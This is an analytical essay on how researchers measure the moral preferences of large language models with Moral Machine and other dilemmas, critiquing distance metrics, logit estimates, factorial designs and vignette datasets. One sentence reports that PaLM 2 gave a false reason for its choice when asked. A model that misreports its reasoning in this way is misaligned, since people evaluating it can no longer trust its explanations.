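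*Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models* (2023), the archive that accompanies the study, illustrates the coding with a scenario that varies the number of characters. A car carries a baby, a female athlete, a female doctor and a cat. The same four characters plus a male athlete are crossing on green. If the car stays on course, it hits a barrier and kills the four in the car, and if it swerves, it kills the five who are crossing. Each group becomes one row of data, which records the group's size, its signal, whether it is in the car, whether it dies if the car stays on course, and whether the model's answer saved it. If the answer is to swerve, the last column is 1 for the group of four and 0 for the group of five.

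The effect of number is the share of larger groups saved minus the share of smaller groups saved. Takemoto estimated this AMCE and the other eight with code published by Awad and colleagues. A positive value means a preference in the direction most human answers favoured, such as humans over pets or women over men.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models then behind ChatGPT, gave a usable answer about 95% of the time. Google's PaLM 2 nearly always did, and the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 did about 80% of the time. A larger Llama 2 almost never did, so Takemoto left it out. The largest effects in GPT-4's answers were for saving humans, larger groups and the law-abiding. PaLM 2 slightly favoured the smaller group. When Takemoto asked why it chose the smaller group, it often gave the false reason that fewer people would die.

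These effects are less reliable than you would expect from the number of scenarios. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that the scenario generator distributed features unevenly between the two case labels, and that relabelling the cases "(A)" and "(B)" reversed almost all of Llama 2's effects.

To compare a model with people as a whole, Takemoto treated the nine effects as coordinates and measured the straight-line distance between the two points. If $m_k$ is the model's effect for feature $k$ and $h_k$ is the human one, the distance is

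$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{9} (m_k - h_k)^2}.$$

The two OpenAI models came closest to the human results, and PaLM 2 was furthest away. One of the nine comparisons may be uneven, because Takemoto's chart marks the human effect for four extra characters but highlights the models' average over one to four. The human effect grows with the number of extra characters, so the chart makes people look more concerned with numbers than a matching average would.

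### Fifty-two models and their updates

Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, repeated the exercise with 52 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others. Most of the older models judged 50,000 scenarios, newer and more expensive ones judged 10,000, and OpenAI's o1 judged 5,000.

GPT-4 hardly changed between March 2023 and January 2024. Its effects for species and number were above 0.9, so it saved the humans, or the larger group, in more than 95% of the relevant scenarios. It favoured women (0.4) and pedestrians (0.5) more strongly than people did (about 0.1 for each). Three Anthropic models, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Haiku, went against the human majority by favouring passengers, less fit people and people of lower status, with effects of about −0.4, −0.5 and −0.3.

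Other models changed a great deal from one version to the next:

| Model and update | Feature | Before | After | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, 001 to 002 | Pedestrians over passengers | −0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro to 1.5 Pro | Pedestrians over passengers | −0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 to later versions | Lawful over unlawful | 0.7 | about 0 | 0.3–0.4 |
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 to January 2024 | Fit over unfit | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

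An effect of −0.7 means that the first Gemini 1.5 Flash spared pedestrians in 15% of the scenarios that set them against passengers. Its successor, which has almost the same name, spared them in 85%. A published effect therefore applies only to the dated version of the model that was tested. It seems unlikely that Google reversed this preference deliberately, and some of these differences may come from changes in how the versions respond to the labels.

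The distances from human judgement ranged from 0.6 for the January 2024 version of GPT-4 to 2.0 for two small models in Google's Gemma 2 family. The median was 0.9 for proprietary models and 1.2 for open ones, but open models with more than 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) also had a median of 0.9. Larger open models tended to be closer to human judgement, with a rank correlation of −0.54 between size and distance. Updates did not reliably bring models closer. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters had a distance of 0.8, while Llama 3.1 at the same size had a distance of 1.6.

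### Distance and model size

In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, which appeared in January 2026, Takemoto looked for a general relationship between size and distance. The study compares 75 configurations with between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion parameters. A configuration is a model in a particular mode, so one model can count twice, once with extended reasoning (intermediate text that the model generates before answering) and once without. The best-fitting curve was

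$$D \propto S^{-0.10},$$

where $S$ is the number of parameters. Ten times as many parameters multiply the distance by $10^{-0.10} \approx 0.79$, a reduction of about 21%. Halving the distance takes about a thousandfold increase, since $2^{10} = 1024$. The two versions of Llama mentioned above differ by as much as that with no difference in size at all.

The power-law curve has an R² of 0.50, so it accounts for half of the variation in the logarithm of distance. A logarithmic curve has an R² of 0.47, but this measures variation in the distance itself, so comparing the two values gives little reason to prefer a power law. The sizes of the proprietary models are also uncertain, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish parameter counts and Takemoto used estimates from the literature.

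Extended reasoning reduced distance mainly in small models. The coefficients of the full regression imply a reduction of about 30% at 1 billion parameters, 9% at 100 billion, and none at around 500 billion. Release date made no detectable difference after controlling for model size. But 95% of the configurations came out in 2024 or 2025, a short period for detecting a trend, and the results may not apply to the leading models of late 2026.

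Takemoto interprets the curve as evidence that moral judgement improves with scale. Ahmad and Takemoto had already written that "larger models generally make better ethical decisions". Both claims depend on distance being a good measure of moral judgement, or at least of agreement with people.

### What a small distance rewards

One way to test the measure is to apply it to imaginary models whose behaviour is completely known. The test below uses the six character dimensions because a single model can have an effect of 1 on all of them at once, by saving the humans in every species scenario, the larger group in every number scenario, and so on. That model could not also have an effect of 1 for staying on course, since it would sometimes have to swerve to save the people straight ahead.

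Ahmad and Takemoto's text gives rounded human effects of 0.6 for species, 0.5 for age, 0.3 for status, 0.2 for fitness and, in most places, 0.1 for gender. It gives the effect for number as 0.6 in some places and 0.7 in others, and the calculation uses 0.6.

A model that flips a coin in every scenario has six effects of 0. Its distance from people is

$$\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.6^2 + 0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2} = \sqrt{1.11} \approx 1.05.$$

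A model that always follows the human majority has six effects of 1, and its distance is

$$\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.5^2 + 0.7^2 + 0.8^2 + 0.9^2} = \sqrt{2.51} \approx 1.58.$$

The coin is much closer to people than the model that sides with them every time. Using 0.7 for number changes the distances only slightly, to 1.11 for the coin and 1.56 for the model. The model's squared distance exceeds the coin's by $\sum_k (1 - 2h_k)$, so the coin is closer whenever the human effects $h_k$ average less than 0.5, and here they average 0.38.

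This is hard to defend, because the coin agrees with people less often than the majority-following model does. Suppose that each imaginary model and a randomly chosen visitor judge the same scenarios, spread equally over the six dimensions. On gender, where visitors save the women about 55% of the time, the majority-following model agrees with them 55% of the time. It agrees 80% of the time on species and 69% over all six dimensions, while the coin agrees 50% of the time on every dimension.

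A third imaginary model does even better on distance. It follows the majority in 38% of scenarios, chosen at random, and flips a coin in the rest, so that all six of its effects are 0.38. It makes no distinction between the importance of species and that of gender. The table adds the three remaining features, on which all three models have an effect of 0:

| Imaginary model | Distance, six dimensions | Distance, all nine features | Agreement with a visitor on the six |
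|---|---|---|---|
| Always flips a coin | 1.05 | about 1.1 | 50% |
| Always follows the majority | 1.58 | about 1.6 | 69% |
| Follows the majority 38% of the time, otherwise flips a coin | 0.48 | about 0.6 | 57% |

The third model matches the best of the 52 real ones by answering at random most of the time. The only information it uses is which side people tend to favour.

The median distance of 1.2 for open models is worse than that of a coin flip, and so is Claude 3 Opus's distance of 1.2. The simplest regression in the scaling study gives a distance of 1.39 at 1 billion parameters, 1.11 at 10 billion and 0.89 at 100 billion, so the distance falls below the coin flip's somewhere around 10 billion parameters. A model can be further from people than a coin flip only if some of its effects are in the wrong direction or far too strong. Much of the improvement among smaller models therefore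 comes from no longer making errors such as saving the smaller group, which is real progress but little evidence of growing moral refinement.

A large distance from human preferences can mean that a model gives features too little weight or too much. The later versions of GPT-3.5 gave almost no weight to age or legality and little to species, and their distance was 0.8 to 0.9. GPT-4o had a similar distance, 0.9 to 1.0, but it saved humans over pets and the lawful over the unlawful much more consistently than people do. Between versions, Gemini 1.5 Flash switched from favoring passengers to favoring pedestrians, as people do, but its gap from people on that feature shrank only from 0.8 to 0.6 because the new version favored pedestrians much more strongly than people.

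Randomness can reduce a model's distance just by weakening its effects. If a model answers at random in a share $r$ of scenarios, every effect is multiplied by $(1 - r)$, which helps any model whose effects are too strong. Consistent with this, *Dropouts in Confidence* (2025) reports that adding noise to models while they answered Moral Machine dilemmas significantly improved their alignment with people. Adding noise may be a useful way to make a model less certain about hard cases, but the improvement does not show that the model has learned anything about what people value.

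A distance of zero may also be undesirable, because calling a small distance "alignment" treats following a rule against choosing by personal features as a fault. A model that followed the German ethics commission's proposed ban on such choices would have effects of 0 for age, status, fitness and gender. If it matched people exactly on everything else, its distance would be $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.62$, slightly larger than GPT-4's smallest.

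The distance combines differences in sign and strength into a single number. A more useful summary would report, for each feature, whether the model's effect has the same sign as the human one and how much stronger or weaker it is. The published AMCEs already contain this information.

### One system compared with many people

Takemoto concluded from the first study that language models may make "more uncompromising decisions" than people. The comparison doesn't support this, because the human figures are averages across people who disagree with one another.

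Take the human effect of 0.1 for gender, meaning that visitors saved the women about 55% of the time. At least three different populations would produce it:

- Everyone is nearly indifferent and saves the women in 55% of cases.
- 55% of people always save the women, and 45% always save the men.
- 10% of people always save the women, and everyone else decides by other features.

In the second population, each person's effect is either 1 or −1, and the average is small only because the positive and negative effects nearly cancel out. GPT-4's effect of 0.4 for gender would be more moderate than any person's in this population.

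A feature's effect on a model's verdicts is estimated from one system's answers, so there are no groups of respondents with opposing preferences to cancel each other out. If the effect is small, either the answers vary from one run to the next or other features decide most of the scenarios. Takemoto's design puts each scenario to the model only once, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. Nine averages do not describe a distribution, because they would be the same for an evenly divided society and for one with no preferences, yet *Scaling Laws* describes the Moral Machine framework as yielding "preference distributions that capture value pluralism".

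Testing whether GPT-4 is more uncompromising than a typical person requires comparing it with individuals. A Moral Machine session has only two gender scenarios, which are too few to show how consistently one visitor would choose. A separate experiment could give each participant dozens of scenarios and compare the spread of individual effects with the model's.

The difference between one system and many people matters for deployment. If a manufacturer installed GPT-4 in every car, the whole fleet would make the same choice in the same situation, whereas human drivers would not. Takemoto's worry about rigid decisions makes sense if applied to this uniformity, even though the model may be no more rigid than many of the people whose answers were averaged.

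### Languages and countries

All of these comparisons use worldwide human averages. Takemoto, who used English prompts, acknowledged in the preprint of the first study, *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023), that these averages leave out cultural differences. Vida, Damken and Lauscher extended the test to ten languages in *Decoding multilingual moral preferences* (2024). Jin, Kleiman-Weiner, Piatti and colleagues studied the same problem in *Language model alignment in multilingual trolley problems* (2024) and found weak alignment with human judgements. A result in English therefore doesn't show how a model behaves in other languages. But translating a prompt changes its wording as well as the culture it evokes, so a difference between languages need not mean that the model has learned different values for different places.

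Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, used the national averages as a benchmark for robots. They replaced the crash with nine situations in which a robot must decide whom to help first, such as whether to help three hotel guests in wheelchairs or one during an evacuation. The choices covered number, age and social status. Four models answered in English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico. There were four styles of prompt and 100 answers per condition, for a total of 57,600 decisions.

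For the human side, they took each country's AMCE and rescaled it over 117 countries:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{AMCE} - \text{lowest AMCE}}{\text{highest AMCE} - \text{lowest AMCE}}.$$

The United States scores 0.68 for saving more people, and Japan scores 0.00. A score of zero marks the weakest preference among the 117 countries. People in every country, including Japan, favoured the larger group on average.

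Ng and Kasneci then compared only the order of the countries. For each pair of countries, they checked whether the model chose the larger, younger or higher-status party more often in the country with the higher human score. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by all pairs, including ties. It is 1 for perfect agreement, −1 for complete reversal and about 0 if the model's choices don't vary by country or match the human order only by chance. Across all models, τ was 0.086. Mistral Large had the highest value, 0.315.

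Using ranks avoids the main fault of the distance measure, since a model no longer gains by matching the strength of an average. But a model that always helps the larger group produces only ties and scores zero, even though it agrees with the human majority in all four countries. Nearly half of the results on number showed no sensitivity to the country, and for GPT-4o the share was 83%. Whether this insensitivity is a failure depends on whether a robot in Tokyo should be more willing than one in Chicago to make three people wait while it helps one.

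Of the four styles of prompt, only the one with cultural examples consistently improved the match. The examples described how people in the country tend to choose, in phrases that Ng and Kasneci had written to fit the human scores. The improvement shows that models can follow such a hint, but not that they had already learned how the countries differ. The larger, younger or higher-status party was also always option A, so a tendency to answer "A" would look like a moral preference. Ng and Kasneci tested for this by subtracting the same small amount from every share of A answers, but that leaves the order of the countries almost unchanged whether or not the model has this tendency. Swapping the options would have been a better check.

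They present the national scores as a description of how preferences vary, and say that robots also need rights-based constraints. This caution matters most for social status. In one of their scenarios, a robot must choose whether to help a chief executive or a homeless patient first with rehabilitation. The human scores come from forced choices that, as Awad and colleagues accepted, had probably exposed a status bias that users would not want a car to act on. A robot that tracked the national scores for status would act on that bias, most strongly in the countries where it is greatest.

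## Full factorial dilemmas and choice models

Most Moral Machine scenarios test one character dimension at a time, so they provide little evidence of how a model trades one feature against another. To vary several features within the same crash, Xu, Sengar and colleagues crossed nine features in a full factorial design for *Where is morality on wheels?* (2025). They gave the resulting scenarios to five models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Mistral-Large.

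In every scenario a self-driving car's brakes fail. In Case 1 it swerves into a concrete barrier, which endangers the passengers. In Case 2 it stays on course and hits the pedestrians. The features are:

| Feature | Passengers | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | 2, 4 or 6 | 2, 4 or 6 |
| Share aged 5 to 29 | 0%, 50% or 100% | 0%, 50% or 100% |
| Share female | 0%, 50% or 100% | 0%, 50% or 100% |
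| Each person's risk of dying | 20%, 40% or 60% | 40%, 60% or 80% |
| Crossing | – | legal or illegal |

Eight features have three levels and one has two, so there are $3^8 \times 2 = 6{,}561 \times 2 = 13{,}122$ scenarios.

Every level of each feature appears equally often with every level of the others, so no two features are correlated, and the analyst can estimate any interaction, including all 36 between pairs of features. But adding one more three-level feature for each group would bring the total to 118,098 dilemmas.

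However, "full" refers only to the features the experimenter varies. The passengers are always in Case 1, Case 1 always comes first, and saving the pedestrians always means swerving. Because this is true in all 13,122 scenarios, the design cannot separate a preference for pedestrians from a preference for swerving or for the answer "Case 1".

### What half a design loses

Half of a three-feature design mixes each feature's effect with the interaction between the other two, and the choice of half can even reverse an effect's sign. Take three two-level features from the driving dilemma, with invented rates at which a model saves the passengers:

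| Passengers | Their age | Pedestrians | Passengers saved | Half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six | Young | Jaywalking | 0.75 | A |
| Six | Older | Lawful | 0.25 | A |
| Two | Young | Lawful | 0.25 | A |
| Two | Older | Jaywalking | 0.35 | A |
| Six | Young | Lawful | 0.65 | B |
| Six | Older | Jaywalking | 0.35 | B |
| Two | Young | Jaywalking | 0.35 | B |
| Two | Older | Lawful | 0.25 | B |

Across all eight rows, jaywalking raises the rate by 0.10 regardless of the other features. Group size affects the rate only when the passengers are young, an interaction of 0.40.

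In half A, the jaywalking rows average 0.55 and the lawful rows 0.25, which suggests an effect of 0.30. In half B, the averages are 0.35 and 0.45, which suggests an effect of −0.10. An experimenter who ran only half A would conclude that the model's verdicts strongly disfavor jaywalkers, while one who ran only half B would conclude that the verdicts favor them.

The size of the error can be calculated by coding each feature as +1 or −1, with +1 for six passengers, young passengers and jaywalking. In half A, the jaywalking code equals the size code times the age code in every row, so the jaywalking estimate is the jaywalking effect plus half the interaction between size and age, which is 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30. In half B, the jaywalking code is the negative of that product, so the estimate is 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10. The estimates for size and age also include interactions, but those are zero in this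 example.

Running both halves removes the problem but requires the full design. With four or more features, the experimenter can choose a fraction in which main effects mix only with interactions of three or more features, which are often small. Drawing scenarios at random avoids perfect overlap between columns in any reasonably large sample, leaving only chance correlations.

### How the five models chose

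Xu and colleagues got a usable answer to every scenario, but the answers hardly varied. GPT-4o mini and Mistral-Large saved the pedestrians every time, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo did so almost every time. Only GPT-4 saved the passengers often enough for a detailed analysis.

The researchers interpret this as a tendency to minimise overall harm. The design makes it possible to check this, because multiplying a group's size by its risk gives its expected number of deaths. More passengers than pedestrians would be expected to die in 19 of the 81 combinations of the two groups' sizes and risks. Each combination occurs in 162 scenarios, so a model that minimised expected deaths would save the passengers in at least 3,078 scenarios. In the most extreme combination, six passengers each face a 60% risk and two pedestrians each face a 40% risk, giving 3.6 expected deaths against 0.8. GPT-4o mini and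 Mistral-Large saved the two pedestrians even in this case.

These two models may have been following a rule about pedestrians, or they may have been answering "Case 1" regardless of its content, and either would produce the same choices. GPT-4o mini's explanations mention pedestrian safety, but only putting the pedestrians in Case 1 for half the scenarios could have shown which was true.

### Reading a logit model

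Xu and colleagues analysed GPT-4's choices with a binary logit. Here the weighted sum of the features is the score, or *utility*, of saving the passengers:

$$U = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_k x_k.$$

The logit turns this score into a probability:

$$P(\text{save passengers}) = \frac{e^{U}}{1 + e^{U}}.$$

A score of 0 means even odds. Raising a feature by one unit multiplies the odds by $e^{\beta}$. The estimates for GPT-4, with positive numbers favouring the passengers, were:

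| Term | Passengers | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| One more person | 0.530 | −0.082 |
| All young rather than none | 2.192 | −0.596 |
| All female rather than none | 1.161 | −0.769 |
| Risk of dying, from 0 to 100% | 10.178 | −4.984 |
| Group size × risk | 0.239 | −0.777 |

The constant was −10.117, and the coefficient for the pedestrians' crossing behaviour was 2.662. The odds of saving the passengers were $e^{1.161} \approx 3.2$ times as high when the car was full of women instead of men.

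The large negative constant is the score when every feature is zero, which describes a crash with no passengers, no pedestrians and no risk. The researchers are therefore wrong to treat it as GPT-4's built-in stance in favour of pedestrians. A better measure is the prediction for a middling scenario, with four people in each group, half of them young and half female, and the middle level of risk for each group. In that scenario, the equation gives the passengers less than a 1% chance of being saved, whichever way the pedestrians are crossing, so GPT-4 did lean heavily towards saving the pedestrians.

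They also conclude that the number of pedestrians did not affect GPT-4, because its coefficient, −0.082, is not statistically significant. But the equation includes an interaction between group size and risk, so this coefficient is the effect of one more pedestrian when pedestrians face no risk of dying, which no scenario includes. At a 60% risk, the effect is −0.082 − 0.777 × 0.60 = −0.55. The effect of one more passenger at a 40% risk is 0.530 + 0.239 × 0.40 = 0.63, so GPT-4 gave the two groups' sizes similar weight.

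The sign for crossing behaviour is uncertain because the article describes the variable inconsistently. Its methods describe the variable as whether the pedestrians are jaywalking, in which case 2.662 means that GPT-4 was more likely to hit jaywalkers. In its account of a later analysis, high values mean that the pedestrians are obeying the law, which would make GPT-4 more likely to hit people crossing legally. The first reading is much more plausible and fits the article's remark that the models blamed pedestrians for traffic violations.

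### Trading people against risk

The ratio of two coefficients shows how much of one feature makes up for a change in another. Suppose four passengers face a 40% risk and four pedestrians face a 60% risk. Adding a fifth passenger raises the score by 0.626, and the ratio shows how much the pedestrians' risk must rise to bring the odds back to where they were.

With four pedestrians, the coefficient on their risk is −4.984 − 0.777 × 4 = −8.092. The increase that cancels the fifth passenger is therefore

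$$\frac{0.626}{8.092} \approx 0.077,$$

or about 8 percentage points for each pedestrian. A rule that minimised expected deaths would require 10 points, since the fifth passenger adds 0.4 expected deaths and so do 10 points spread over four pedestrians. On this trade-off GPT-4 is not far from the rule, even though it rarely saved the passengers.

Replacing four older passengers with four young ones adds 2.192 to the score, as much as adding 3.5 passengers. All these ratios are rough, because the 95% interval for the passenger-number coefficient alone runs from 0.017 to 1.044. Calculating an interval for a ratio would also require the correlations between the estimates.

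A ratio of two coefficients becomes meaningless when the denominator is close to zero. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models choose between hotel rooms in Hong Kong. They divided each feature's coefficient by the price coefficient to estimate how much extra a model would pay for that feature. When the prompt described the guest as a business traveller whose company was paying for everything, the estimate for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was HK$92,562 a night for access to the hotel club, although the most expensive room in the experiment cost HK$3,200. The estimate was this high because price had almost no effect on the model's choices.

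### When a model is too consistent

A logit can be fitted only if the choices are somewhat inconsistent. Suppose a model always books the cheaper of two rooms, and let $x$ be 1 when room A is cheaper and −1 when room B is. A logit with no constant then gives every observed choice a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-\beta})$, which is 0.88 when $\beta = 2$, 0.993 when $\beta = 5$ and 0.99995 when $\beta = 10$. A larger coefficient always fits better, so no finite value is best. Statisticians call this *perfect separation*. Software either reports a failure or stops at a large coefficient with an enormous standard error, which should not be reported as a moral weight.

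Gemini 3.1 Pro did this when Reusens and colleagues described the guest as a student travelling on a tight budget. They reported its rule, which was to always choose the cheapest room, instead of fitting a logit. For GPT-4o mini and Mistral-Large in the driving dilemmas, the constant itself goes to minus infinity because the models never save the passengers, whatever the features. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo varied their answers, but too little to give significant estimates. The prompt may have contributed to this lack of variation, because Xu and colleagues revised its wording over five rounds of testing until the answers were stable.

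They used decision trees for these two models and GPT-4. A decision tree repeatedly splits the scenarios on whichever feature best separates the two answers, and a feature's importance is its share of the total improvement in separation. The most important feature was the share of young pedestrians for GPT-4 Turbo (0.41) and the expected number of pedestrian deaths for GPT-4o (0.47).

These importances are less informative than a set of coefficients because they add up to 1 however little there is to explain. The tree is built to reduce Gini impurity, a measure of disorder that is 0.5 when the two answers are equally common and only 0.02 when 99% of the answers are the same. An importance of 0.41 for GPT-4 Turbo is therefore a large share of a very small amount, and neither this tree nor GPT-4o's contains any set of conditions under which the model would usually save the passengers. GPT-4's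 tree does contain such sets of conditions. One requires more than three expected passenger deaths, which only six passengers at a 60% risk can produce. Together they cover at most 432 scenarios, far fewer than the 3,078 in which minimising expected deaths would favour the passengers.

Penalizing large coefficients makes the logit estimates finite again, but their size then depends on the penalty. Average effects can still be computed for a perfectly consistent model, and for GPT-4o mini they are all zero. Those zeros are accurate for these scenarios, but they don't show what would change the model's answer. Harder cases might, so if six passengers against two pedestrians never changes a model's answer, the next experiment should try twenty against one.

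### Comparing coefficients between models

Even when the logit works for two language models, their coefficients are not on the same scale. The logit assumes that each option has a utility plus a random error, and that the chooser takes the option with the higher total. With people, the error covers whatever the analyst has not measured. Reusens and colleagues ran their language models at temperature 0, which minimises random variation in the output, and interpreted the error as unexplained differences between dilemmas.

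The data do not reveal the size of the error separately. In Bierlaire's note *Derivation of the logit model*, a scale parameter $\mu$, which grows as the error shrinks, multiplies every weight:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\mu V_i}}{\sum_j e^{\mu V_j}}, \qquad V_i = \sum_k \beta_k x_{ik}.$$

Only the products $\mu\beta_k$ affect the probabilities, so only they can be estimated. If all the estimated coefficients double, the chooser may care twice as much about every feature or be half as noisy. The usual convention sets $\mu$ to 1, which hides the difference. As $\mu$ goes to infinity, the choices become deterministic and the estimated coefficients also go to infinity.

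The hotel study shows how badly a direct comparison can go wrong:

| | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient for club access | 1.94 | 9.94 |
| Coefficient for price | −1.17 | −13.25 |
| Extra price accepted for club access | HK$1,874 | HK$849 |

Gemini's coefficient for the club is five times Llama's, but Llama's estimated willingness to pay for it is more than twice Gemini's. Gemini's coefficients are larger for almost every feature because its choices follow the features more closely. Dividing one coefficient by another removes $\mu$, so ratios can be compared between models, as can signs and predicted probabilities. Raw coefficients for several language models, or for a model and a human sample, mix the weight each gives to the features with how consistently it chooses.

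### Whether there are stable weights to estimate

A logit also assumes that a score for each option can explain the choices. If a language model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, no set of scores can explain its choices. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, looked for such cycles in five models. Each question described two moral violations, such as disloyalty and physical harm, and asked which was worse. The researchers read the probability of each answer from the model's first output token. They gave each model 12 sets of questions, covering six levels of severity in two presentation orders, for 60 sets in all.

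In 36 of the 60 sets, the majority answers fitted a single ranking. Only 13 sets fitted a general random utility model, which allows answers to be drawn from a mixture of several rankings. A logit with one fixed utility per violation always meets both conditions, so it cannot be right for most of these sets. A constant preference for the first option might explain some of the failures, and reversing the order of the options changed the ranking or its violations in 26 of 30 comparisons. The models also answered without extended reasoning, and using it might have made them more consistent.

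Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's probabilities over its 12 sets. On these averages, four of the five models passed both tests, with nearly the same ranking. Gemini had failed the mixture test in all 12 separate sets but passed it on its averages. Similarly, the coefficients of one logit fitted to thousands of pooled answers may summarise those answers well on average even if the language model did not apply those weights in any particular kind of case.

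### Whether combined attributes add up

If the effects of features add, a model's choices between people who differ in age and between people who differ in gender should predict its choices when they differ in both. Xu, Zhu and Yan (2026), in *Bias in Decision-Making for AI’s Ethical Dilemmas*, collected data that could test this. They gave nine models four dilemmas: whom to give a lift on a snowy night, whom to rescue from the sea, whom to throw out of an overloaded balloon, and whom to hit when the brakes fail. The people differed in age, gender, dress, colour, race, looks or disability, or in one of the 21 pairs of these features. Each model answered each of the 28 versions of each dilemma 50 times, giving 5,600 answers per model and 50,400 in total.

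Xu, Zhu and Yan report that preferences were clearer when attributes were combined, especially the preference for good-looking people. They suggest that models can hide their preferences in simple choices but not in complicated ones. Before accepting that explanation, one needs to know how clear the preferences would be if the attributes' effects simply added together.

The logit gives a neat answer. Let $u_a$ be the utility of an age and $v_g$ the utility of a gender. If utilities add, the probability of choosing a given combination from all nine is

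$$P(a, g) = \frac{e^{u_a + v_g}}{\sum_{a'} \sum_{g'} e^{u_{a'} + v_{g'}}} = \frac{e^{u_a}}{\sum_{a'} e^{u_{a'}}} \times \frac{e^{v_g}}{\sum_{g'} e^{v_{g'}}} = P(a)\,P(g).$$

If the utilities of age and gender add, their choice shares multiply. A model that rescues the eight-year-old 60% of the time when only age differs, and the feminine person 50% of the time when only gender differs, should pick the feminine eight-year-old 30% of the time from all nine combinations of age and gender. If it picks her 45% of the time, either the attributes interact or the model chooses less randomly when the options differ on both attributes. Less randomness would widen the differences across all nine shares, whereas an interaction would affect particular combinations.

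Xu, Zhu and Yan did not make this comparison. They averaged each attribute's frequency over all its partners, which removes the information about particular pairs and changes the chance baseline. A model that picks at random gives each of the three ages a frequency of 0.33 in the single version, but about 0.12 under the formula for combined attributes, because most pairs of categories have nine combinations. A frequency of 0.20 is therefore below chance in the single version but well above chance in the combined version.

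Changes in how often models decline to choose could explain at least part of the result more simply than concealment. In the single-attribute versions, models most often avoided naming anyone when the people differed in gender, colour or race. Adding a second attribute evened out these rates across the categories. A model that won't choose between three people who differ only in race may choose once they also differ in age, and its answer would then count as a choice of race as well.

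The order of the options may also have affected the results. In the article's list of attributes, "modest", "black" and "good-looking" come first in their categories, and "luxury", "yellow" and "unpleasant-looking" come last. The models generally favoured the first three and avoided the last three. If the prompts kept the list's order, as the published example does for gender, a tendency to name the first person would produce much of this pattern. It would also explain the odd result in the brake-failure dilemma, where the models mostly chose to hit the eight-year-old and the modestly dressed person, both listed first. But it cannot explain the balloon dilemma, where they mostly threw out the 70-year-old and the person in luxury clothes, both listed last.

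## Dilemmas generated from causal templates

Most of the features in the driving dilemmas are facts about people, such as their age, number or risk of dying, and an experimenter can change them by swapping a few words. Moral psychologists are at least as interested in how a harm comes about: whether it is the means to a good end or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether someone caused it or merely allowed it. These features are harder to vary, because turning a means into a side effect usually requires a different story. Researchers can look for them in vignettes psychologists have already published, or have a language model write matched stories from a *causal template*, a story skeleton based on a diagram of what causes what.

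### Features coded in published vignettes

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MoCa*, transcribed 206 stories from 24 papers in cognitive science. In 144 of them the question is whether someone or something caused an outcome, and in the other 62 it is whether an act was morally permissible. Two experts annotated each story with the features that the original papers had studied. The moral stories had five:

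- whether the harm was a means or a side effect
- whether it was avoidable
- whether the agent used personal force, for instance by pushing someone
- whether the agent also benefited
- whether the agent intervened on the source of the harm (a hijacked plane) or on its victims (the people in the building it is about to hit).

Twenty-five people answered yes or no to each story, which gave 5,150 human answers to compare with those of models from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

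The researchers sorted the answers into "yes", "no" and "ambiguous" and counted how often a model's answer fell in the same class as people's. Larger models generally did better, and GPT-4 did best, but it agreed with people on only 41.9% of the 62 moral stories. People were split on 29 of the stories, so a program that always answered "ambiguous" would have agreed with them on 46.8%.

The study's main result was that a model could agree with people more often overall and still weigh the features quite differently. People found a harm more permissible as a side effect than as a means, but no model showed a clear preference. Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 shared people's reluctance to approve of personal force. People were more willing to approve of an act that also saved the agent, while those two models leaned towards acts that benefited others. The models are now outdated, but the method for estimating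 the effects has a weakness that still matters.

Nie and colleagues estimated each AMCE by comparing average answers across all the stories. The levels came with the stories rather than being assigned at random, so the estimate for a level also includes the effects of anything else that tends to accompany it.

Suppose a trolley story has two versions, and 40% of people approve when the death is a means and 60% when it is a side effect (these numbers are invented). The dataset also contains a story about breaking a trapped man's arm to pull him from a burning car. This story has only a means version, and 90% approve. Average approval is now 65% for means and 60% for side effects, so people appear to prefer harm as a means, even though approval was 20 points lower for means in the trolley story, the only matched comparison. A regression on all five coded features would not fix this, because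 none of them distinguishes a broken arm from a death.

The pooled averages mix comparisons between versions of the same story with comparisons between unrelated stories. Comparing only versions of the same story would fix this. The data include some of these pairs because the original psychologists often changed just one or two features of a story.

### From a causal graph to eight stories

In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) built matched comparisons into their dataset, OffTheRails, from the start. It has 50 scenarios with eight versions of each, for a total of 400 stories.

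They began with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. It contains an action, a harm and a good outcome. The first feature is how these are connected:

$$\text{means: action} \to \text{harm} \to \text{good} \qquad\qquad \text{side effect: harm} \leftarrow \text{action} \to \text{good}$$

The second feature is whether the harm is avoidable (evitable). In the inevitable versions, an external cause that nobody can prevent would produce the harm anyway. The third is whether the agent acts (commission) or fails to act (omission). In the omission versions, something else causes the harm, and the agent could prevent it but doesn't.

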